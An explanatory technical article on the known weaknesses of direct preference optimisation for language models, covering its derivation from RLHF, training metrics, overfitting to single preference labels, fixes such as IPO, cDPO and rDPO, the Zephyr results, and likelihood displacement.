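# Known weaknesses of direct preference optimisation (DPO)

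## How DPO works and how its results are measured

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on people's preferences between responses. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a more direct way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard method.

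Developers still use DPO in 2026, though often as one stage among several. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how two open model families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, are trained first to imitate example answers, then with DPO, and then with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says that DPO produces a good model but not the best one, and that most labs have the engineers to run methods that could produce a better one.

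### The pipeline that DPO shortened

RLHF for language models usually has three stages. The best-known example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. First, the team used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train GPT-3 to imitate example answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, contractors ranked the model's outputs on 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores a response to a given prompt. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels to train the fine-tuned model to produce responses with higher scores. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

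In reinforcement learning the model under training goes by the name of policy, written π, and π(y|x) is the probability that it produces response y to prompt x. A policy that trains on the score alone can drift into text on which the reward model is unreliable. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early remedy, a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started from. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, subtracted the same kind of penalty from the reward model's score r:

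R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. β controls how strongly this movement is penalised. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

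Cameron Wolfe explains in *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* that the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), keeps four networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value network that estimates the expected reward. Some newer algorithms omit the value network, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, but the policy must still generate fresh responses throughout training. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and it generates no responses during training. Wolfe adds that DPO still fits a reward model, which it stores inside the policy, as the derivation shows.

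### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the objective of RLHF's last stage. For a reward function r, find the policy that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where the expectation runs over prompts from the dataset and responses from the policy.

This problem has an exact solution on paper. Write the KL divergence as an expected log ratio, flip the sign and divide by β, and the task becomes to minimise the expected value of log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)) ). The denominator is the reference model's distribution with every response reweighted by its reward. It doesn't sum to one, so divide it by its own sum over all possible responses, Z(x). What remains to minimise is then a KL divergence between the policy and the normalised distribution, plus a term that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions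 are identical, so the best policy is

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it sums over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the same equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last step brings in the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that people prefer one response to another depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

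P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here y_w is the chosen response, y_l the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Substitute the expression for the reward, and β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. It depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels. Replace the ideal policy with the trainable one, take the negative logarithm of the probability that the label records, and the result is the DPO loss for one pair:

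L = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

Each of the two terms is an implicit reward, and their difference is the reward margin. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the substitution loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt imply the same preferences and the same best policy, and each family of such functions contains exactly one of the form β log( π/π_ref ).

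The gradient of the loss gives the direction of each training step. With r̂ for the implicit reward, it is

∇L = −β σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) ( ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) )

The final bracket raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The σ factor is a weight between 0 and 1. It is near 1 when the implicit rewards rank the rejected response far above the chosen one, 0.5 when they tie, and near 0 when the chosen response is far ahead, so training concentrates on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that when they raised one probability and lowered the other without this weight, a method called unlikelihood training, the model's summaries degenerated into one word repeated over and over.

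For example, suppose β is 0.1, the default in the 2023 paper, and the reference model gives the chosen response in a pair a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −45. Large negative values are normal because a response's log-probability is a sum over all its tokens (word fragments). After training, the policy gives the two responses −48 and −53. The implicit rewards are then 0.1 × (−48 + 50) = 0.2 and 0.1 × (−53 + 45) = −0.8, so the reward margin is 1.0. When the policy begins as a copy of the reference model, the loss for every pair starts at −log σ(0) = 0.693. For this pair, training has reduced the loss to −log σ(1.0) = 0.313 and the gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.27.

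With β = 0.1, shifting the odds between the two responses by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, produces a margin of only 1, which means the implicit rewards predict a 73% chance that people prefer the chosen response. With β = 0.5, the same shift would produce a margin of 5 and a loss of about 0.007. A larger β therefore lowers the loss with a smaller shift, which is how it is supposed to keep the policy close to the reference model.

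### Where the derivation can fail

The equivalence with RLHF rests on assumptions, and two recent theoretical papers work out what happens when they break.

One of DPO's assumptions is that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. If people prefer response A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model requires them to prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the true figure is also 73%, people still have a consistent ordering, but no assignment of rewards reproduces all three percentages. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds on the extra loss that such preferences cause. A bigger network doesn't remove this extra loss, because the mismatch comes from the form of the loss function.

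The other assumption is that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that real networks can't, since they have far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses. Their counterexample has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter that can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. If most of the data compare the first response with the third, DPO makes the first more likely, and the second, which has the highest reward, becomes less likely. The average reward falls below its starting value, even with unlimited, noise-free preference data. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the loss, and report that it agrees better with held-out human preferences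 than DPO does. Their analysis covers large β, where the policy stays near the reference model, and a one-parameter policy is far simpler than a language model. The example proves that the equivalence doesn't always hold, but it is harder to say how much of DPO's trouble in practice comes from this source.

### Four measures

Held-out loss is the DPO loss on preference pairs kept out of training. If it rises while the loss on the training pairs keeps falling, the policy is overfitting.

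Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, an open-source training tool, logs it during every run alongside the average reward margin. Wills and colleagues, who call it contextual preference accuracy, explain that a pair counts as correct when the policy's ratio of chosen to rejected probability is higher than the reference model's. The rejected response may still be more likely than the chosen one, and both may have lost probability, so a high reward accuracy doesn't establish that the model writes better responses.

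*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. The reference model isn't used. Chen and colleagues consider this the more practical of the two accuracies because users receive samples from the policy, not from a ratio of two models. Response length tends to lower ranking accuracy, because chosen responses are usually longer and longer responses tend to have lower total probability. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length corrects for this, but it's unclear how to sample from the resulting scores. Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy to study how training works and don't recommend it as a measure of a model's quality.

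The pair from the worked example separates the two accuracies if training stops early, say at −49 and −46:

| | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Reward margin | Loss | Implicit rewards | Policy's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −50 | −45 | 0 | 0.693 | tied | wrong |
| Training stops early | −49 | −46 | 0.2 | 0.598 | correct | wrong |
| Full training | −48 | −53 | 1.0 | 0.313 | correct | correct |

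Win rate is the only one of the four measures that requires the model to generate text. Two systems answer the same prompts, a person or a judge model picks the better response to each, and a system's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. The figure means little unless the opponent, the judge and the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, are known. Stiennon and colleagues compared their models' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model beat the posters' summaries 61% of the time, while a model ten times its size that had only supervised training beat them 43% of the time. Correcting for length reduced the preference for their models' summaries by about 5%.

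### What the 2023 paper found

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In the most controlled one, a small model had to write positive continuations of film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the researchers could plot the reward each method achieved against its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, outperforming even a version of PPO that had access to the classifier's scores.

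The summarisation task used preference data that Stiennon and colleagues had collected and a 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-J. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO won about 61% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 57%. The team checked GPT-4's judgements against those of human raters. Both figures are for temperature 0, the best setting for PPO, whose results deteriorated much faster than DPO's as the temperature rose. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The team used β = 0.5 and hardly tuned it, so DPO may have had room to improve. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

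The evidence from dialogue is weaker because the team had no working PPO system to compare with DPO. DPO did improve on the chosen responses in the dataset. The reference model had been fine-tuned on those same responses because no SFT model was available. The team tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned base model. As a rough substitute, they sampled 128 responses to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well or better. In 2023, the claim that DPO matches PPO therefore rested on the sentiment experiment and one summarisation dataset, with no model above 6 billion parameters.

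The original DPO paper also reports that DPO's win rate in dialogue fell slightly late in training. It suggests over-optimisation, in which a model's responses get worse during training even if its loss is still improving, as a possible explanation, but leaves the question open.

Later work has documented several weaknesses in DPO. It can overfit the preference labels, and it can make the chosen responses less likely. It trains on a fixed set of responses, many of which the policy would never have generated. Its training metrics predict win rates poorly. Its results depend on the choice of reference model, and its loss sets no target margin between chosen and rejected responses. It also usually needs supervised fine-tuning first.

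## Overfitting to the preference labels

A preference label records which response was preferred, but not by how much, and most DPO datasets have only one label per pair. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argued in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that such labels can leave the DPO loss without a finite minimum. When this happens, β no longer keeps the optimal policy close to the reference model.

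### When a preference looks certain

Suppose everyone prefers response A to response B. In the Bradley-Terry model, σ( r(A) − r(B) ) must then equal 1, which requires an infinite gap between the two rewards. For two responses, the formula for the best policy gives

π(B)/π(A) = ( π_ref(B)/π_ref(A) ) exp( −( r(A) − r(B) )/β )

An infinite reward gap makes the ratio of the rejected response's probability to the chosen response's probability zero for every positive β. A developer who sets β to 100 to keep the policy close to the reference model therefore gets the same optima as one who sets it to 0.01. Because the DPO loss constrains only the ratio, some of these optima give the chosen response almost no probability.

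Few preferences are unanimous, but a small sample can make them look so. Say 80% of people prefer A. With many labels for the pair, four in five of them for A, the average DPO loss at reward margin m is

−0.8 log σ(m) − 0.2 log σ(−m)

The loss is lowest when σ(m) = 0.8, so the best margin is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, about 1.39. β now determines how far the policy must shift the log-odds between the two responses to reach that margin. The shift is 13.9 if β is 0.1, but only 2.8 if β is 0.5.

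Suppose 80% of raters prefer response A to response B, and the dataset has one label for the pair. If the label favours A, the loss is −log σ(m), where m is the implicit reward margin of A over B. This loss keeps falling as m grows, so there is no finite best margin. One time in five the label favours B, and the loss then pushes the policy without limit towards the response that most people like less. A few more labels don't remove the problem, because five independent raters would still all choose A about a third of the time, which again leaves no finite best margin.

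| Reward margin for A | Loss on the one recorded label | Expected loss on a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1.39 | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.649 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1.007 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 2.000 |

Beyond a margin of 1.39, the training loss keeps falling while the expected loss on new labels rises. At a margin of 5, the policy predicts new labels worse than it did before training.

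Azar and colleagues showed the effect on a toy problem with no prompts and three possible responses. They recorded one label for each of the three pairs, with the labels consistent with a single ranking, and trained for 18,000 steps. DPO put all the probability on the top response at every β they tried. In a second test, DPO gave zero probability to a response that had never won a comparison. They expect this case to be more common in real data, where many responses appear only once.

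Unlike this toy policy, a language model uses the same weights for every pair. Two similar pairs with opposite labels pull the weights in opposite directions, which can keep both margins finite. The argument therefore applies to a language model only if the network is flexible enough to fit each pair more or less separately.

*C2-DPO* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that the KL penalty protects against overfitting. It shows that the DPO loss can also be derived from an optimisation problem whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset, whereas the penalty in RLHF covers every response the policy might write.

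### Does a separate reward model help?

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model learns from the same labels with the same Bradley-Terry loss, so its ideal rewards are infinite too. Azar and colleagues observe that real reward models never reach infinite rewards, because regularisation leaves them underfitted. Their scores stay finite, so the KL penalty in the reinforcement learning stage works as intended. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection.

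The experimental evidence is mixed. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a method that restores the reward model and trains the policy to match its scores. It did about as well as DPO and IPO (Azar and colleagues' alternative to DPO) on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, got a less favourable result for reward models. They trained GPT-2 Large on 10,000 preference pairs for a film-review task like the one in the DPO paper. On clean labels, DPO and PPO both reached an average reward of 0.99. With 40% of the labels flipped at random, DPO scored 0.88 and PPO, which uses a separate reward model, scored 0.78. The experiment used one small model and extreme noise, but it shows that a reward model doesn't always make training more robust.

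### Identity preference optimisation

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to how RLHF and DPO convert preference probabilities into rewards. They write both methods as special cases of maximising the average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) minus β times the KL divergence, where y comes from the policy and y′ from a fixed comparison distribution μ. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, setting Ψ to the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), recovers RLHF and DPO. Log-odds are infinite at q = 1, and they rise slightly more when q goes from 99% to 99.9% than when it goes from 50% to 90%.

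Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses Ψ(q) = q instead, so a response's reward is its average win rate against μ, which can't exceed 1. Write h for the reward margin divided by β:

h(y, y′) = log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) − log( π(y′)/π_ref(y′) )

As in the DPO derivation, the normalising constant cancels when one compares two responses, and the best policy satisfies

h(y, y′) = ( P(y beats μ) − P(y′ beats μ) ) / β

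The win rates on the right are unknown. Azar and colleagues proved that a squared loss has the same minimum if the recorded label replaces them, with 1/β as the target for h when y won and 0 when it lost. Each pair enters the loss once in each order. Listing the chosen response first pulls h towards 1/β, and listing it second pulls h towards 0. The two squares add up, apart from a constant and a scale factor, to

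L_IPO = ( h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2β) )²

The target for h is finite and corresponds to a reward margin of 0.5 for any β. If β = 0.1 and the chosen and rejected responses have reference log-probabilities of −50 and −45, the target is 5. The policy reaches it if, for example, both log-probabilities become −48. Raising h above 5 increases the loss.

β also regains its function. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and everyone prefers the first, IPO's best policy gives it a probability of 0.993 at β = 0.1, 0.73 at β = 0.5 and 0.62 at β = 1. DPO gives it a probability of 1 every time.

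A drawback of IPO is that it gives every recorded pair the same target margin, whether the chosen response is barely better than the rejected one or far better. With many labels per pair, averaging would restore the difference, and an 80% preference would have a best margin of 0.3. With one label per pair, the best margin is 0.5, which still exaggerates the preference, but much less than DPO does. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) uses a separate reward model to adjust training pair by pair. IPO's measure of quality also depends on μ, so the same response can score higher or lower depending on which alternatives people compared it with.

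Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems and left language models to future work. On the film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, Chowdhury and colleagues measured an average reward of 0.82 for IPO and 0.88 for plain DPO, though the scores of individual reviews varied widely under both methods.

### Label smoothing and noise-robust losses

Another repair keeps DPO's logistic loss and softens the labels. Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023. It treats every label as wrong with probability ε:

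L_cDPO = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

With ε = 0.2, this is the loss for the 80% preference above, so the best margin is again ln 4. In general, the best margin is ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 2.2 for ε = 0.1. IPO's target margin of 0.5 corresponds to an ε of about 0.38, which would be a very pessimistic assumption about how many labels are wrong.

Chowdhury and colleagues object that smoothing introduces a bias. Averaged over random label flips, the cDPO loss doesn't equal the DPO loss on clean labels. Their alternative, robust DPO (rDPO), does:

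L_rDPO = [ −(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

cDPO and rDPO change DPO's gradient weight, σ(−m), in opposite directions. cDPO subtracts ε, so training widens the margin up to the target and narrows it beyond that. rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε), so training always widens the margin. rDPO therefore gives every pair more weight than DPO does, including the mislabelled ones, and relies on correct labels to outnumber wrong ones. For a single pair with a single label, its loss falls without limit as the margin grows. rDPO corrects errors that average out over many similar pairs, but it doesn't solve the problem that Azar and colleagues described.

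On the film reviews with 40% flipped labels, rDPO kept its average reward at 0.99 while cDPO fell to 0.83. Chowdhury and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data without adding noise, and set ε to 0.1. rDPO improved the SFT model's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses by 51%, DPO by 46% and cDPO by 39%, so label smoothing did worse than no correction. Both rDPO and cDPO require a developer to estimate ε.

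Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates that more than a quarter of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue dataset are noisy. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that DPO's β already contains an assumption about this noise. β equals the strength of the KL penalty divided by the annotators' noise scale, which the usual derivation fixes at 1. Tuning β therefore changes both the penalty strength and the assumed noise scale.

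Several methods from 2026 try to identify the unreliable pairs instead of applying one ε to every pair. For each pair, *PLC-DPO* (2026) weighs the possibilities that the label is right, that it is flipped, and that the responses are tied. With 5% to 30% of labels flipped, it did better against DPO trained on clean labels than the other robust methods in the comparison did.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used the same setup, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 20,000 comparisons. Its policies beat clean-label DPO in 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% of comparisons when 10%, 20% and 30% of labels were flipped, respectively. Oddly, the win rate rises with the noise, and detecting wrong labels can't fully explain this. In the same experiments, *PLC-DPO* spread its corrections evenly, so a flipped pair received no more correction than a correct one. Part of the gain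 may therefore come from softening labels in general, although this is hard to reconcile with cDPO's poor results in 2024.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested a larger model, Mistral 7B, with 20% of labels flipped. Its method, which gives less weight to pairs with fragile reward margins, had the highest raw win rate of the methods compared. On length-controlled win rate, it was only slightly ahead of Dr. DPO, an earlier robust method.

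### Early stopping and the Zephyr result

The simplest defence is to stop training before the margins become extreme. DPO's gradient weight helps by falling from 0.5 at the start to 0.2 at a margin of 1.39 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Lambert recalls in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that DPO caught on only after people had found suitable data and surprisingly low learning rates. Low learning rates also keep the policy from moving far.

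The best-known evidence on whether overfitting does harm comes from *ZEPHYR*. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) built the chat model Zephyr by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on about 200,000 dialogues and then training it with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four responses each, all rated by GPT-4. For each prompt, they used the highest-rated response as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They set β to 0.1 and the peak learning rate to 0.0000005.

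After one epoch (one pass through the data), the model had perfect accuracy on the training pairs, which the team read as strong overfitting. Their best model was still one trained for three epochs of DPO. It scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, compared with 7.00 for a model trained for one epoch. On AlpacaEval, its win rate against an older OpenAI model was 90.6%, compared with 86.1% for the one-epoch model.

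The Zephyr results partly support the criticism that DPO overfits to preference labels. A network with 7 billion parameters can fit tens of thousands of labels, so shared weights don't guarantee much protection against overfitting. But the close fit did no visible harm, and further training improved the chat scores.

This doesn't refute Azar and colleagues, whose argument is about the size of the margins. Accuracy depends only on their sign, so a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 10. Training also ran for three epochs at a very low learning rate, so it may well have stopped far from the optimum where β has no effect.

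The choice of judge also favoured Zephyr. GPT-4 rated the training data and graded both benchmarks, so a model that closely fitted GPT-4's preferences was likely to do well. Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 tends to favour verbose answers and models distilled from it.

In Zephyr's experiments, longer DPO training lowered performance when the model had gone through more than one epoch of SFT. In other experiments, win rates fell within the first epoch of both DPO and IPO training. Zephyr's three epochs of DPO therefore aren't a safe default, although perfect training accuracy is a poor reason to stop training.

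### Generalisation bounds

Theorists have tried to bound how well a policy trained on a finite set of labels will predict new ones. Such a bound has to rule out margins that grow without limit. Gopalan and colleagues do this by studying an idealised loss in which the labels for each pair occur in their expected proportions. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) offers finite-sample guarantees but assumes that the training loss has an attainable minimum, which is false when each pair has one hard label and the policy is flexible enough.

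Chowdhury and colleagues derived what they describe as the first error bound for DPO. They assume that the policy's parameters are bounded and that the SFT model's responses cover the relevant features well. For policies that are linear in their features, the error then shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of preference pairs. If a share ε of the labels is flipped, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs to reach the same accuracy. That is 1.6 times as many at a 10% flip rate and 25 times at 40%.

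Im and Li study training that stops after a limited number of steps, which is closer to normal practice. Their theory assumes single-token answers and prompts whose internal representations form two clusters, one for each correct answer. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error on new pairs stays near zero until the flip rate is close to 50%. If they are loose, accuracy falls at much lower flip rates, and the number of pairs needed again grows with 1/(1 − 2ε)².

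Im and Li found the same pattern when they trained Llama 3.1 8B for two epochs on Anthropic's persona datasets. It took more noise to reduce accuracy on a behaviour whose positive and negative examples the model separated clearly than on one whose examples lay close together. An instruction-tuned version of the model was more robust to noise, and a 3-billion-parameter model was less robust.

Im and Li's bound covers DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, whose loss is zero once the margin reaches 1. Tang, Guo and colleagues had grouped the three in one family, where the shape of the loss determines how strongly it regularises the policy. While margins are small, all three losses push in the same direction, and IPO's finite target for the margin matters only later in training. Im and Li measured accuracy on held-out pairs, not the quality of generated responses.

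In October 2026, Wills and colleagues published a bound on the excess loss that relies on limiting the margins. They confirm that the ideal margin is the log-odds of the true preference. This is infinite for a unanimous preference, and they assume there are none. They also cap every response's score between −B and B, which standard DPO doesn't do. The bound includes a sampling error proportional to log(1 + e^(2B))/√n, which grows almost linearly with B, so without a cap the bound would give no guarantee.

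The result also gives a loose bound on reward accuracy. Accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most the square root of twice the excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.02 guarantees only that accuracy is within 20 percentage points of the best. Wills and colleagues ran no experiments.

### Easy pairs in multimodal models

Developers use DPO to discourage models that answer questions about images from describing things that aren't in the picture. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) sorted held-out preference pairs by how easy it was to tell the two responses apart. During training, rewards for the easy pairs became much higher than those for the hard ones. The team calls this overfitting, although its evidence is this gap and a loss of general ability, not a rising held-out loss.

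LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on GQA, a test of visual reasoning, fell from 62.0 to 45.3 after DPO. Qiu and colleagues estimate each pair's difficulty with two existing vision-language models and multiply β by a factor between 1 and 2. Easier pairs get larger values, so the model needs to shift less to fit them. This raised the GQA score to 59.8 and reduced the model's hallucination rate on another benchmark from 35.7% under plain DPO to 28.0%. Discarding the easiest half of the pairs raised the GQA score only to 56.3 and lowered the score on SeedBench, a broader test, from 57.7 to 52.2.

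The figure of 45.3, the most extreme case, comes from model weights that another team had released. DPO lowered the GQA score of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 only from 63.0 to 60.9. When Qiu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 pairs from a dataset rated by GPT-4V, plain DPO scored 59.8 and their method 60.3.

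## Preferred responses that become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. A policy can therefore reach the same loss by making the chosen response more likely or by making both responses less likely, provided that the rejected one falls further.

In the worked example, with β = 0.1, training moved the log-probability of the chosen response from −50 to −48 and that of the rejected response from −45 to −53, which gave a loss of 0.313. If they had fallen to −60 and −65 instead, the implicit rewards would have been −1.0 and −2.0, so the reward margin would still have been 1.0 and the loss 0.313. But the chosen response would have been about 22,000 times less likely than under the reference model.

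By 2024, several teams had reported that preferred responses can become less likely during DPO training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), defining it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the training loss improves. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so other responses must gain whatever the chosen and rejected ones lose. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

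### What the loss permits

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) proved in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* how far displacement can go in an idealised case. Their theorem assumes no prompts, no response that appears in more than one pair, and a separate policy parameter for each response. The optimal reward margin for every pair is then infinite, whatever the value of β. If the reference model gives each response a probability strictly between 0 and 1, a policy minimises the loss exactly when the total probability of the rejected responses approaches zero and each chosen response keeps some probability, however small. Almost all the probability can therefore go to responses that appear nowhere in the training data.

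Fisch and colleagues think these conditions are more realistic than they look, because a policy has billions of parameters and most pairs have only one label. The theorem describes the minima of the loss, but it doesn't establish which one the policy approaches during training. Explaining why chosen responses lose probability in practice requires looking at what a single update does.

### Pairs that differ in few tokens

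An early explanation is that the two responses in a pair are nearly identical. *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) showed in controlled settings that DPO can make the preferred response less likely when the pair has a small edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one response into the other.

Suppose two solutions to a maths problem differ only in one digit, which one of them gets wrong. The tokens before the digit follow identical text in both solutions, so their contributions to the loss cancel, but the tokens after it follow different text, so theirs don't. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. When training raises or lowers the log-probability of a token that has probability p, it pushes the token's score up or down in proportion to 1 − p.

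Suppose a later token appears in both responses, with probability 0.95 after the right digit in the chosen response and 0.80 after the wrong digit in the rejected one. DPO pushes the token's score up with strength 0.05 in the chosen response and down with strength 0.20 in the rejected one. The network's internal state is almost the same in both places, so the two pushes act on almost the same weights. The downward push is stronger, so the correct token becomes less likely in the chosen response.

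### Similar internal representations

Displacement also happens when each response is a single token, so shared text can't be the whole explanation. Razin and colleagues tested this with OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on statements the model had to agree or disagree with. They trained each model with one epoch of SFT on suitable answers and then 100 steps of DPO on one prompt.

Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03. The displacement was benign because the tokens that gained probability were other spellings of the same word, such as a lower-case "yes". Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose by an average of 0.40 in the first five steps.

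The OLMo-1B result is less alarming over the full run, because by step 25 most of the probability had moved to a lower-case "no". The reported falls also measure the largest drop between any two steps, so some start from a peak during training and overstate the change from start to finish. The experiment shows that displacement can occur with short responses and few training examples. Displacement also appeared in base models without SFT and in models trained with IPO.

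Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the vectors a language model uses to score tokens. The model turns the text so far into one vector, the hidden embedding, and each token in the vocabulary has its own vector. A token's score is the dot product of the two. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

Suppose "No" has the vector (1, 0), "Never" has (1.5, −1) and "Yes" has (−1, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (−0.5, 1). Adding this difference to the hidden embedding changes the score of "No" by −0.5, of "Never" by −1.75 and of "Yes" by +0.5. "No" has gained 1.25 on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained on both. Subtracting "Never" from "No" removes most of what made "No" a negative answer, because the two words have much in common. DPO also adjusts the tokens' own vectors, which always favours the chosen token,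 so displacement occurs only if the change in the hidden embedding outweighs that effect.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure that they call the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Write H_w for the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the chosen response and H_l for the same sum over the rejected one. Then

CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

A high score means the rejected response's vectors point in much the same direction as the chosen response's and have at least as large a sum. The derivation treats hidden embeddings as free parameters and sets a group of coefficients to one, although only about 69% of those coefficients were positive in practice.

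The score nevertheless predicted displacement well. The team ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each. The higher a group's scores, the more the chosen responses' log-probabilities fell, without exception, and in the groups with the lowest scores they rose. Edit distance didn't predict displacement on the same data, so the account in *Smaug* seems to describe a special case. In pairs with high scores, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one, because most hidden embeddings have positive dot products and a longer response adds more of them to the score.

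### Pushing down text that is already unlikely

To find where the lost probability goes, Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trained models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters and tracked the probabilities of many kinds of response, including rephrasings of the chosen and rejected ones. None of these became more likely during DPO.

One proposed explanation is called the squeezing effect. Lowering the log-probability of one token raises every other token's score in proportion to that other token's current probability. Suppose the next-token probabilities are 0.90 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.01 for the rejected token. One update with a step size of 1 changes them to 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. Because the rejected token started at only 0.01, most of A's gain comes from B, which the update wasn't meant to change.

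To test this, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at every position in each chosen response. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves more slowly, from −130 to −90. Probability had moved to the tokens that were already most likely, whether or not they were good. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could be why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

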